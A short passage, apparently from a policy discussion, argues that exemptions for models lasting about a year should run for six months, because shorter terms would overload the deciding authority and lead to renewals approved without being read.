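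The strongest practical reason against very short exemptions is the authority's workload. Officials who had to decide on every exemption every two months might approve renewals without reading them. Six months seems a reasonable starting point for models that last about a year, because it gives a developer time to finish a study and the authority would have to consider each case no more than twice.
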